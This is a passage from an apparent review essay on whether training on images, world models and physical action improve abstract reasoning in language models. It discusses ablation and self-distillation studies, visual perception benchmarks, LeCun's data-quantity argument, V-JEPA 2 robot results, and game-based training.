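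The study compared the text-only models Qwen2.5 and Mistral Nemo with their image-trained versions, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The image-trained models did well with the picture, but with the program they did about as badly as the text-only models, with or without worked examples or step-by-step reasoning. The study also found no more information about the shapes in the internal activity of the image-trained models than in that of the text-only ones.

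When the largest model reasoned step by step, it often got the total number of shapes right, because it could follow lines that form a closed loop. The models had more trouble telling a rectangle from a trapezium, since both have four sides and differ in their angles.

A model could work out the angles with arithmetic. Suppose a shape has corners at (0,0), (4,0), (4,2) and (0,2). Its first two sides, written as distances across and up, are (4,0) and (0,2). Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0, which means the sides meet at a right angle. If the corners are (0,0), (6,0), (4,2) and (2,2), the first two sides are (6,0) and (−2,2). The sum is −12, so the angle is not a right angle, and the shape is a trapezium. The task therefore shows that these models didn't use a mental picture, but it doesn't show that they needed one. A stronger model might solve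 it by keeping track of numbers, as GPT-6 Astra did with the ARC games.

Singh and colleagues distinguish two possible results of image training. A model with *weak multimodality* can answer questions about pictures but handles text exactly as it did before. A model with *strong multimodality* also handles text differently, and does better on text problems that a picture would help solve. The usual training on questions about pictures produced only weak multimodality.

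### Training a model to match what it would have seen

Singh and colleagues then tried to produce the strong kind. They used a method called self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself:

1. They made two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a teacher and a student. The teacher never changed.
2. The teacher received a picture of some shapes. The student received only the program that draws them.
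3. At the point where each model was about to reply, the researchers compared the two models' internal vectors at every layer.
4. They adjusted the student's parameters to bring its vectors closer to the teacher's.

Neither copy was told to count or given the correct counts, but after training the student usually counted shapes from programs more accurately than the original image-trained model and the text-only model. Training used pictures with at most four shapes, but the student also did better on programs with up to eight. The gains were modest when the prompt included worked examples.

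The improvement came with slightly lower scores on other tests. The student fell from 72.49% to 70.14% on a broad test of knowledge and from 60.33% to 59.10% on a set of common-sense tests.

This experiment shows that the picture holds useful information that ordinary image training does not carry over to text. But the student also had a lot of practice with the kind of program it was later tested on, and the other two models had none. The teacher's vectors probably reflect how many shapes of each kind are in the picture, so copying them may have given the student something close to the answers. To separate these explanations, researchers could give a text-only model the same programs with written descriptions of what they draw. If it improved as much, the student's gain would come from being told about the shapes, not from anything specific to vision.

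### Removing a direction from a model's activity

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, used ablation to test whether image-trained models draw on anything visual when they have only text, which comparing scores can't show. They tested ten models from six families.

Such a model turns patches of a picture into vectors, just as it does words. The researchers averaged the vectors for text, averaged the vectors for images, and took the difference:

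v = (mean text vector − mean image vector), scaled to length 1

The result, v, is the direction in which text and images differ most on average. Vectors in Chameleon-7B, a model made by Meta, have 4,096 numbers, but the calculation is the same with two. If the mean text vector is (5, 1) and the mean image vector is (2, −3), the difference is (3, 4). Dividing that by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, 0.8).

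The researchers then gave the model a question in words and removed this direction from the vectors it computed along the way:

h ← h − α(h·v)v

Here h is one of the model's vectors, and h·v measures how far h points along v. The number α sets how much of that component to remove, with 1 meaning all of it. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and h is (4, 2), then h·v = 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. With α = 1, the result is (4, 2) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, −1.2). This vector has no component along v, since 1.6 × 0.6 − 1.2 × 0.8 = 0, and the part of h at right angles to v is unchanged.

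If the model uses this direction for spatial reasoning in text, removing it should hurt performance on spatial questions but not on others. One set of questions describes a walk ("Turn left. Take two steps. Turn around. Take two steps.") and asks whether you are back where you started. Another asks for the value of a logical expression such as "not (True and False)".

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction at a single layer lowered accuracy on the walking questions by 27.6 points and raised it on the logical expressions by 5.6, a gap of 33.2 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

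#### How strong the Chameleon result is

The result is weaker than it looks because Chameleon-7B was already bad at these questions. It got 42.0% of the walking questions right, although guessing between the two possible answers should give about 50%. After the ablation it got about 14%. If the model had only lost track of the route and started guessing, its score would have gone up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that on yes-or-no tasks like this one, part of the change comes from which answers the model tends to give, not from its reasoning.

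Their better evidence comes from Qwen3-VL-8B, which could do the tasks. On four-option questions about what someone would see from another position, removing the direction cut its accuracy from 59.3% to 27.3% on the easy set and from 68.7% to 26.0% on the hard set. Guessing would give 25%. The model still answered nearly every question, so the drop came from wrong answers, not missing ones. Removing random directions changed the scores by at most four points.

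However, the direction affects more than spatial reasoning. Zhang and colleagues gave the same model stories in which objects are repainted, and asked what colour one of them ended up. Removing the direction lowered accuracy from 100% to 79.3% with three repaintings, and from 96.0% to 44.0% with twelve. In the larger Qwen3-VL-32B, the same change cut accuracy at recalling the colours and materials in a description from 100% to 29%. The researchers therefore call the effect "vision-shaped" instead of spatial, and they do not claim that the models form anything like a picture.

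The way the researchers chose the direction is also a reason for caution. For Chameleon-30B, seven ways of finding a direction from the difference between text and images produced no useful effect. An eighth, which passed whole images through the model's own image-processing system, gave a gap of 33.2 points. The researchers have a plausible reason for preferring the eighth, since images normally enter the model this way. But choosing the direction, layers and strength separately for each model makes them more likely to find an effect somewhere. To guard against this, they tested random directions and, for some models, checked the chosen strength on questions they had not used to choose it.

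#### The same direction in text-only models

To test whether image training had created these directions, Zhang and colleagues also removed them from text-only models. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model from Meta, changed accuracy on the walking questions by 2.0 points, compared with 27.2 points in the equivalent test on Chameleon. The researchers conclude that image training introduced the direction Chameleon uses.

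This is a weak comparison, because Meta trained Chameleon from scratch on text and images together rather than building it from LLaMA-7B. Two models trained separately can store the same information along different directions. Removing Chameleon's direction from LLaMA may therefore have removed nothing important, even if LLaMA has a direction of its own with the same function.

The result was different for the Qwen models, which are more closely related. Removing a direction found in Qwen2.5-VL from the text-only Qwen2.5-7B produced a gap of 18.5 points between spatial questions and the others. For Qwen3-8B, also text-only, the gap was about 34 points, though every task got about five points worse. So text training alone had already led these models to depend on such a direction. Zhang and colleagues say that image training strengthened it and made its effect more specific.

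It is doubtful that the direction has much to do with seeing. In the Qwen3-VL models, photographs and random coloured dots produced almost the same direction at the most important layer, so it can't contain much about what the photographs show. It may mainly mark the difference between image input and text input, and happen to overlap with something the models use to keep track of several objects at once. The repainting results fit that explanation but don't prove it.

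### Why use is not need

If ablating a visual direction destroyed a model's spatial reasoning and nothing else, this would show that the model uses that direction. Spatial reasoning might still be possible without it, because a model never trained on images might have learned to do the same thing another way.

People born blind use parts of the visual cortex when they do arithmetic. If a magnetic pulse to that area made a blind person worse at sums, we would conclude that this person's brain uses the area for arithmetic, but not that arithmetic needs it, since sighted people do sums without it.

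Ablation also changes a finished model without giving it a chance to adapt. Each layer learned to work with the usual output of earlier layers, and ablation removes part of that output. With further training, the model might recover the lost performance in another way. Zhang and colleagues found that adding the direction back one layer later restored 8.0 of the 13.2 points that Chameleon-7B had lost in that run. But adding random directions restored 6.8 points on average, so the recovery is weak evidence about what the direction contains.

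If even one text-only model does a task as well as image-trained models, the task doesn't need image training. On the turning test, the text-only Qwen2.5-32B beat its image-trained counterpart, so its higher score can't have come from image training.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of task explains some of the disagreement. Image training helped most when the model had to keep track of which things in a text belonged together, such as people and cities, or objects and their directions. It didn't help when the model had to work out an angle from coordinates. A picture shows many objects at once, each with its own colour, shape and place, so learning from pictures is practice at tracking which features belong to which object. This would explain why image training helps even with a non-visual question such as who lives in Mumbai.

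The largest effects come from the narrowest tests. Image training added 32 points in a small model that had learned a single artificial task, and 39 in a comparison where a limit on reasoning may have held back the text-only model. On Guo and colleagues' broad set of questions, it added three or four points, and for one pair of models that gain nearly disappeared when they reasoned before answering. The strongest current models all reason at length, so the three or four points are probably the better guide to any benefit for them.

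The training method also matters. Singh and colleagues found no benefit from the usual method, which trains a finished language model on questions about pictures. The two methods that clearly changed how a model handled text both linked words and pictures directly. Buzeta and colleagues gave their model the same problems in both forms, and Singh and colleagues trained theirs to imitate, when given text, its own response to the picture. If most image-trained models learn only to answer questions about pictures, that would help explain why *The Grounding Gap* found that image-trained Qwen3 models rate words no more like people do than text-only ones.

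Chalmers predicted that the advantage of image training would disappear if a powerful text-only model received the same information in words. Buzeta and colleagues' small model seems to be an exception, because pictures helped it even though its text problems already contained everything the pictures showed. But the pictures gave it a better method, not knowledge of how anything looks. The most useful follow-up would be to train the same model on text that scatters the shapes as freely as the pictures do. If it then did as well on long lists as the image-trained version, variety would explain the benefit, and pictures would be only one way to supply it.

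## Where models fail with pictures and physical scenes

The studies of matched pairs asked their questions in words. When a question comes with a picture, even the strongest models sometimes make mistakes that most people wouldn't, such as miscounting the mugs on a table. The model may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and then reasoned badly. Only the second would be evidence of weak abstract reasoning.

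### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, more than half of them with a picture. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. Four people tried one question from each group without any tools, and the researchers kept only groups where at least three got it right. People answered 90.8% of the remaining questions correctly, typically in about a minute.

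The researchers then gave every question to 18 models, six times each. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 86% on a stricter score, which measures how often a model gets all four questions in a group right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in total. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The models' average is higher because their mistakes bunch together on particular questions.

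Another language model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception. A second model, used as a check, classified 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path in the picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Many wrong answers were close, such as a count that was off by one.

Longer reasoning did little to fix these mistakes. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbol-handling questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision questions. Across a larger set of candidate questions, people did best on vision and worst on the mathematical ones, while models did the reverse.

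The 73% figure applies to this set of questions, not to everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. Models are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on the vision questions by the strict measure, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%. Neither was among the models used to choose the questions. Still, *HumanSightBench* (2026) reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, and *StateSight* (2026) found that misreading the input image was the largest category of error in its spatial puzzles.

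### The same problem, typed and as an image

Comparing vision questions with word questions can't fully separate perception from reasoning, because the questions differ. A better test gives a model the same problem as typed text and as an image. Some researchers add a third version, in which the model copies out the text in the image and then solves the problem from its copy. If this restores the score, the model could already read the image.

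Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, did this with 500 mathematics problems, which they turned into images of black text on a white background:

| Model | Typed text | Image | The model's own copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3B | 50.9% | 39.9% | 52.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7B | 63.8% | 58.3% | 64.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8B | 75.5% | 70.9% | 76.4% |

The models scored 5 to 11 points lower when they worked from the image, and recovered the whole loss when they worked from their own copy. Lau and colleagues conclude that the models can read the problem and can solve it, but don't fully use their reasoning skill when the problem arrives as an image. They also report that Qwen3-VL had correctly copied 92% of the image problems it got wrong. That is much weaker evidence than the recovery in the last column, because the model got about a quarter of the problems wrong even as typed text,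 and would presumably have missed most of those in any format.

Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, found one reason for this. Most of the models they tested wrote answers 8.6 to 85 times shorter when the problem came as an image, and skipped the step-by-step working. On school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B got 93.6% right from typed text and 30.7% from images, but 94.8% when it first copied the text from the image and then solved the problem in a separate step. Training models on their own typed-text reasoning, paired with the images, closed the gap. Shorter answers are probably not the whole explanation, because Lau and colleagues ruled them out as the cause in their tests.

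The loss also depends on the details of the image. A different font could change a model's accuracy by up to 38 points. Nearly all the models answered questions about scientific papers better from pictures of the pages than from the text, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same on the arithmetic problems from images (96.5%) as from text (95.8%). The gap hasn't disappeared in newer models, though. Lau and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash fell from 82.0% to 77.8% on graduate-level science questions when the questions came as images.

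### When the picture contains shapes

Images of text are easy for these models because they can turn them back into words. In *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?*, Levental (2026) tested what happens when they can't. He made 15 grids of 15 by 15 cells, with 24 to 94 cells filled in, and drew each grid as two images. One showed empty cells as dots and filled cells as hash signs, and the other showed the cells as plain white or black squares. The models only had to copy out the grid, without using any software.

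Levental scored the copies with F1, which combines two figures. Precision is the share of the cells a model marked as filled that really were filled, and recall is the share of the filled cells that it found. On the squares, Claude Opus had a precision of 34.5% and a recall of 25.9%, so

F1 = 2 × 0.345 × 0.259 / (0.345 + 0.259) ≈ 0.296, or 29.6%.

Counting correct cells would be misleading. Claude got 66.9% of the cells right, but a program that left every cell blank would have got about 73%, because only about 60 of the 225 cells in an average grid were filled.

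| Model | Characters (F1) | Squares (F1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.4% | 29.6% | 53.8 points |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 84.0% | 39.2% | 44.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Thinking | 62.8% | 28.7% | 34.1 points |

Copying a grid requires almost no reasoning, so this is a failure of perception. On the fuller grids, Claude marked too few cells, ChatGPT marked far too many, and Gemini drew neat L-shapes and crosses that weren't there. When Levental printed a small 1 in each black square and a 0 in each white one, Claude and Gemini copied the emptiest grid perfectly. He suggests that models locate things accurately in a picture mainly when they can recognise them as text. The experiment was small, with one run per condition on models from early 2026, but the gaps are large and appear in models from three companies. The results also fit the sharp drop that Beger and colleagues found when they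 gave models coloured-grid puzzles as pictures instead of digits.

Models also have trouble with pictures of ordinary things. *TokenSwap* (2026) replaced words in questions with pictures of what the words meant. Replacing one word lowered models' accuracy by 13.5 points, and replacing more lowered it by around 20. Adding blank white images to the original text barely changed accuracy, so the longer input did not cause the drop. The drop was smaller in models that reason before answering.

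### Geometry with and without the diagram

*MIRROR* (Ye, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, on geometry problems, where a diagram ought to help most because people usually start by drawing one. The model got 29.6% right when the text stated everything, 10.5% when the diagram carried the essential facts, and 26.8% with the full text and the diagram, so adding the diagram didn't help on average. Singh and colleagues cite another study in which Qwen3 models did best on mathematics problems given only as text.

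In one of Ye and colleagues' problems, each side of a triangle has a semicircle that touches the other two sides. In the diagram, each semicircle's diameter covers only part of its side, but the model took it to cover the whole side and calculated a wrong answer. It got the answer right when given the same problem in words.

The diagram sometimes worked better, however. Another problem gives four points, A (−3, 0), B (1, −1), C (0, 3) and D (−1, 3), and asks for the smallest possible total distance from a point P to all four. Given only the words, the model searched through possible positions and estimated 8.74. With the diagram, it found the exact answer. The distances from P to A and C add up to at least the length of AC, and exactly that length when P is on the segment AC. The same is true of B and D, so the best P is where AC and BD cross, which the diagram makes obvious. The total there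 is 3√2 + 2√5, or about 8.71.

The diagram gave the best results on 38% of the problems. Both that figure and the 19-point gap between words and diagrams exaggerate the usual difference, because the researchers deliberately picked problems that the model almost never solved in one form but could solve in the other.

In some other comparisons, models do better with diagrams. *FormalAnalyticGeo* (2026), which tests problems about curves and coordinates, reports that the best model got 77.6% right with images, while the best score on text alone was 42.0%. The gap is so large that the text may lack facts shown in the diagrams, so it is weak evidence that models reason better from pictures. *NoReGeo* (2026) found that adding a full picture to the text helped with most kinds of simple geometry question, but not with comparing areas. In *M3Kang* (2026), people found mathematics problems with figures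 easier than problems in words alone, but every capable model did better on the ones in words.

### Models that draw as they think

Some newer models can generate images while they reason, much as people use mental imagery. *MentisOculi* (Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this helps with five kinds of puzzle that people naturally solve by picturing the steps. In one, based on the game Rush Hour, the player moves cars out of the way so that a red car can leave a car park. The cars stand at odd angles, so the model can't reduce the scene to a grid.

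When given pictures, every model scored at or below chance at the hardest level across the five puzzles. Five people, two of them researchers on the study, solved more than 60% of the car park puzzles at that level. Zeller and colleagues then wrote out the same car parks as numbers, giving each car's centre, size, angle and direction of movement. People would find this version very tedious because they would have to calculate which cars would collide. With the numbers, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 did about as well as the five people had done with the pictures.

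The models that drew as they reasoned were generally no better than the ones that reasoned only in words, and often worse. One problem was that they made mistakes in their drawings, and each mistake carried over into the next step. But even when given correct drawings of every step, they did much better than the models that reasoned in words on only one of the five puzzles, fitting shapes into an outline. On two folding puzzles, they only matched the models that reasoned in words. The models therefore had trouble using pictures as well as making them. Giving GPT-5.1 about 13 times as many reasoning tokens also made little difference.

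This is evidence about how these 2025 models work, not about whether pictures can ever help a machine reason. It suggests that the collision problem itself wasn't too hard for them.

### Physical common sense

Physical common sense includes knowing that a cup falls when nothing holds it up, or that a ball still exists after it rolls behind a box. People often give it as their first example of something text can't teach. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of published failures, classes predicting physical events as "embodied" reasoning, which it defines as reasoning that depends on physical interaction with an environment. This assumes that such predictions require interaction, which is the point in dispute. A model that predicted physical events correctly from text alone would be doing "embodied" reasoning without any interaction.

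Their sorting of failures by type is more useful. Fundamental failures come from how language models are built and trained, so they appear across many tasks. Other failures are limited to a particular area. Robustness failures occur when a model seems able to do a task but gets it wrong after a slight change in wording.

Most of the leading models' remaining errors on *Humanity's First Exam* look like the last type. Each of the 11 best models could solve at least one question in every group, and when one of the top 12 made a mistake in a group, it usually missed only one of the four variants. But averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict score came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries. In 8% of wrong answers, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook answer to an altered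 riddle.

Only four of the 136 groups (16 questions) test common sense about the physical world, and Kelly and colleagues give no separate score for them. Longer reasoning raised the strict score on these groups by 13.8 points on average, compared with 1.9 points for counting objects. Physical mistakes may therefore be partly reasoning mistakes that a model can catch by checking its work, but 16 questions are too few to show how reliable the latest models are.

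Lists of failures also go out of date quickly. Song and colleagues, drawing mostly on studies from 2025 and earlier, report that even advanced models struggle to infer a rule from a few examples. The best models of late 2026 solve more than 90% of the ARC puzzles designed to test this ability.

### Poor perception or missing grounding?

If a model misreads a diagram, its answer is weak evidence of how well it reasons. We wouldn't judge a blind mathematician's ability by a test on unlabelled drawings. In both the collision puzzles and the copied-out mathematics problems, models solved in words or numbers what they had failed to solve from an image.

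The fault still matters a great deal in practical work. The model that misjudged the semicircles went on to solve a different problem from the one it was given, and careful reasoning afterwards could not have corrected that. The same would happen if a model misread which pipes connect in an engineering drawing. A description in words or coordinates avoids the problem when one exists, and a model can sometimes write software to measure the picture. Neither helps much with a photograph of a cracked bridge if nobody has noticed the crack yet.

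A supporter of grounding can instead see these failures of perception as a symptom of missing grounding, not a separate fault. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) describes how vision-language models often rely on which words usually go together and neglect the picture. Levental's results with grids suggest that even their ability to locate things depends on recognising text. A model that can define a square but can't find the black squares in a grid also does badly on Harnad's test of picking out the things that words name. Song and colleagues report a related view, that people build basic mental skills by acting in the physical and social world, while language models learn passively from text and so never develop some of these skills properly.

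It is fair to describe many current models as weakly grounded, but if their grounding is this weak, their success at abstract problems counts against the claim that abstract reasoning needs strong grounding. Abstract reasoning and perception also vary separately from model to model. On the strict score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Gemini 4 Hydrogen got 93.3% on the mathematical and symbol-handling questions and 47.9% on the vision questions, while GPT-6.1 Terra got 86.6% and 71.4%. These are easy questions, and two models are only an illustration, but if abstract skill depended closely on good perception, we wouldn't expect the model with much worse perception to do better on the abstract questions.

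## Whether acting in a world adds something that text and images lack

People learn much of what they know about the physical world by doing things and seeing what happens. A child learns that water spills by tipping a glass too far. Text and photographs record what other people did or saw, so neither gives a model the results of its own actions. Some prominent AI researchers think this feedback is the most important thing language models lack.

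### LeCun's argument about planning

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs. In *World Models*, a lecture at Brown University, LeCun (2026) contrasts two ways to build an agent. One maps each situation straight to an action. The other uses a world model to predict the results of actions, and searches for a series of actions that reaches the goal. He puts agents built on language models in the first group and says they cannot imagine the effects of their actions.

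His example is a trip from his New York office to Paris. At the top level, the plan is to get to the airport and take a plane. Getting to the airport then becomes the goal for the level below, where the plan is to go down to the street and find a taxi. The higher levels predict further ahead in less detail, so nobody has to plan the journey as a series of muscle movements.

LeCun argues that current AI is missing something because it can win mathematics olympiads but can't clear a dinner table, while a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours. This is a good argument that robots need something language models don't have. It does little to show that abstract reasoning needs action, because he lists proving theorems among the things AI already does.

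His claim about planning also looks weaker now that GPT-6 Astra has achieved a near-perfect score on the ARC games, usually with fewer actions than people needed. That is hard to do without predicting what an action will change. But Astra's training included images as well as text, so its success doesn't show that text alone would be enough.

### Has a four-year-old seen more data than a language model?

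LeCun also argues from quantities of data. He compares the text that trains a large language model with what a child's eyes take in by the age of four:

- Text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes = 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes
- Child: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 1 byte per second ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The arithmetic is correct, and the figure for text is close to the 28.5 trillion tokens used to train GLM-5. A person reading nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much text. The child's total is about 28% larger.

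The result depends heavily on the data rate assumed for each nerve fibre. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, records an earlier version in which each fibre carried 10 bytes per second and the child had seen 50 times as much data as the largest models. If the current calculation used that rate, the child would have seen about 13 times as much. With the new rate, a developer could reverse the result by collecting 50% more text, and LeCun presumably wouldn't accept that this solved the problem.

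The larger problem is the assumption that raw bytes measure useful information. LeCun's former team trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, about 60 times a four-year-old's waking life. If an hour of video counts for as much as an hour of sight, V-JEPA 2 has taken in about 80 times as many bytes as a large language model. It can recognise movements and guide a robot arm, but it has nothing like the general ability of a child or a language model. This shows that the number of bytes predicts ability badly, though it doesn't prove that the data lacked something, because V-JEPA 2 is a small model with about a billion parameters.

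Blind children are another problem for the comparison. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun says they get their data through touch. If so, either touch delivers about as much data as two million optic nerve fibres, or a child can manage with far less data than the calculation suggests. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because people born blind reason about as well as sighted people.

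LeCun has an answer to the complaint that most of what a child sees is repetitive. In the version Le records, he says a system needs repetition to learn by predicting missing parts. That is plausible for gravity, since one falling cup is much like another, but it doesn't help with prime numbers, which a child learns about mainly through other people's words. The calculation also counts what a child sees, not what the child does. It could at most show that a model needs more video, so the case for action rests on the planning argument alone.

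### Fei-Fei Li's case for spatial intelligence

In her 2025 essay *From Words to Worlds*, Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who founded the company World Labs, calls spatial intelligence the scaffolding of human cognition and says it drives reasoning "even on the most abstract topics". She argues that a loop of perception and action drove the evolution of intelligence long before language existed, and that children spend their first months learning through play.

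Her historical examples are meant to show discoveries that text alone can't capture. Watson and Crick found the structure of DNA by moving metal plates and wire around until the pieces fitted. Eratosthenes measured the sun's angle at Alexandria as about 7 degrees when it cast no shadow at Syene, and used this to work out the size of the Earth.

Li's DNA example supports her case well, because the answer was a shape and Watson and Crick found it by handling a model. Her example of Eratosthenes measuring the Earth is less convincing. The sun's angle differed by about seven degrees between two cities, which is about a fiftieth of a full circle, so the Earth's circumference is about fifty times the distance between them. Somebody had to go outside and measure a shadow, but the reasoning can be stated in a sentence. Li's examples show that people make discoveries by looking and handling, but not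 that a system given the measurements would need to do the same.

### How world models learn

The term "world model" covers quite different systems. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) sorts them by what they produce. Renderers produce pictures for people to look at, simulators produce a description of the scene that a program can compute with, and planners produce actions.

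LeCun favours a design called a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what will happen instead of the picture itself. The best-documented example, V-JEPA 2, is trained in two stages (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025).

In the first stage, software hides parts of a video. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into vectors, and another predicts the vectors for the hidden parts. If the correct vector for a hidden patch is (0.2, 0.9) and the prediction is (0.3, 0.7), the error is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, and training adjusts both networks to reduce it. Prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every patch the same vector. To prevent this, the correct vectors come from a second encoder whose parameters are a slow-moving average of the first one's. The system doesn't have to predict each leaf on a tree, so it can learn what is predictable, such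 as the path of a ball.

Action enters only in the second stage. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a robot arm. It takes the current frame, the arm's position and a movement command, and predicts the vectors for the next frame. To plan, the system gets a picture of the goal. It tries hundreds of possible movements in the predictor, carries out the one whose predicted result is closest to the goal, and then repeats the process from a new frame.

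A generative world model predicts the images themselves. LeCun objects that this fails for video because so much is unpredictable. If a ball might roll left or right, the single prediction with the smallest average error is a blur of both. Many current generators avoid the blur with diffusion, in which a network learns to remove random noise added to images. The network can then start from pure noise and produce one sharp possibility instead of an average.

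World Labs' *Atlas*, released in September 2026, is a generative model of this type, trained from scratch on text, images, video and 3D data. It produces images, up to a minute of video, and 3D scenes. Given an exact camera path, it predicts what the camera would see after moving, and moving a camera is a limited kind of action.

### What world models can do

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2 on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data. They compared it with Octo, a robot-control model trained to copy recorded movements. Each figure combines ten attempts from each laboratory.

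| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

This is impressive after 62 hours of robot video, but it falls well short of the planning LeCun describes. For the pick-up tasks, the researchers supplied pictures of the intermediate steps, so they had already broken the task into parts. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked. Predicting vectors took 16 seconds per action, while Cosmos, which predicts video images, took four minutes. But *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) notes that nobody can look at the vectors and see what the system expects.

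In one of World Labs' demonstrations, Atlas generated aerial views of Stanford's main quadrangle from two to 25 photographs taken on the ground. It invents the parts that a small set of photographs doesn't show, but reproduces the real place if it has more.

None of these demonstrations tests abstract reasoning. The nearest evidence comes from other models that generate video. In *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*, Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) compared a video model, which received grid puzzles as pictures, with Qwen3-4B, a text-only model of similar size, which received the same puzzles as text. After a little extra training on the tasks, the video model solved 16.75% of the ARC puzzles and the language model solved 8%. The video model also learned to find routes through grids from as little as a tenth of the examples.

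The results suggest that the format mattered more than any knowledge of the physical world. The video model had a clear advantage on two-dimensional patterns, where a picture shows which cells are neighbours and a line of text doesn't. On patterns in a single row, which text represents just as well, the two models were about equal. The language model was better at finding checkmate in one move, probably because so many people have written about chess. Both models also scored far below the 89.0% that the text-only DeepSeek V4 Flash later reached on the first version of ARC.

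Video models that produce convincing footage often reason very badly. In *ViGoR-Bench* (2026), Kling 1.6 scored 77.0% for the visual quality of its process but 1.6% for reaching the right result. In *WorldReasonBench* (2026), every video generator tested had difficulty with logic.

*StepJEPA* (2026) also applied LeCun's training idea to logic problems without images, training language models to predict vectors for their own reasoning steps. On one set of deductions, a very small model trained from scratch got 99.25% right with this method and 50.75% without it. With a larger pretrained model, the method made almost no difference on one test (94.4% against 95.0% without it) and did worse on the hardest problems of another (47.2% against 64.0%). These models had no video or robot, so any benefit came from the prediction method.

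### Games that improve mathematics

If acting builds general reasoning, practice at acting should help with unrelated problems. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it saw two views of an object and said whether the object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model earned a reward for right answers and saw no mathematics during training.

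The researchers then tested it on mathematics problems with pictures, on geometry, and on arithmetic about scenes of coloured blocks. They also varied the Snake training to find out what mattered:

| Extra training | Mathematics | Geometry | Block scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 44.8% | 54.9% |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6% | 57.1% | 81.7% |
| Snake, words and pictures | 49.4% | 55.0% | 82.6% |
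| Snake, words only | 48.5% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| Snake, rewards for random moves | 47.5% | 47.5% | 55.4% |
| Snake, copying the right moves | 38.0% | 32.1% | 71.5% |

The transfer is real, because rewarding random moves produced almost none. But the gain in mathematics was only about three points, and by far the largest gain was on the block scenes. Most of the improvement appeared even when the model received the Snake board as a written description, so most of it didn't depend on seeing the game.

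During training, the model answered questions about positions recorded from games that another program had played, so its own moves didn't determine what it saw next. The instructions also included hints, such as finding the nearest apple by adding the horizontal and vertical steps to each one, which is practice with coordinates. Training also made the model's answers longer, so part of the gain may come from more reasoning.

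*SPIRAL* (2025) comes closer to real action. Its models played complete games against themselves, so each move affected what came next. The games were zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. Without any practice on mathematics, the models raised their scores on reasoning tests by up to 10.5%. The habit of working through cases one by one carried over to mathematics almost completely, but calculating expected values carried over much less.

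In both studies, learning from the results of attempts worked better than imitating good moves. Imitation made Xie and colleagues' model worse at mathematics than it was before. This is decent evidence for learning by trial and feedback, but weak evidence that bodies or space matter, because an attempt can be a written answer and the feedback can be a score.

### What robot training does to reasoning

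Training a model to control a robot is the most direct test of embodiment, and at first it tends to harm the model's performance. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-VL was trained on robot movements alone, its score on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects appear in a picture, fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers, which does not mean it could no longer recognize the objects. Adding an equal amount of ordinary picture questions to the training did not prevent the decline.

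Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, attribute the loss of general abilities after training on robot data to the mismatch between that data and the internet data that trained the original model. They avoided the loss by describing each movement in ordinary language and changing the model only slightly. *LangForce* (2026) reports keeping general abilities by making the robot's actions depend more strongly on the instruction.

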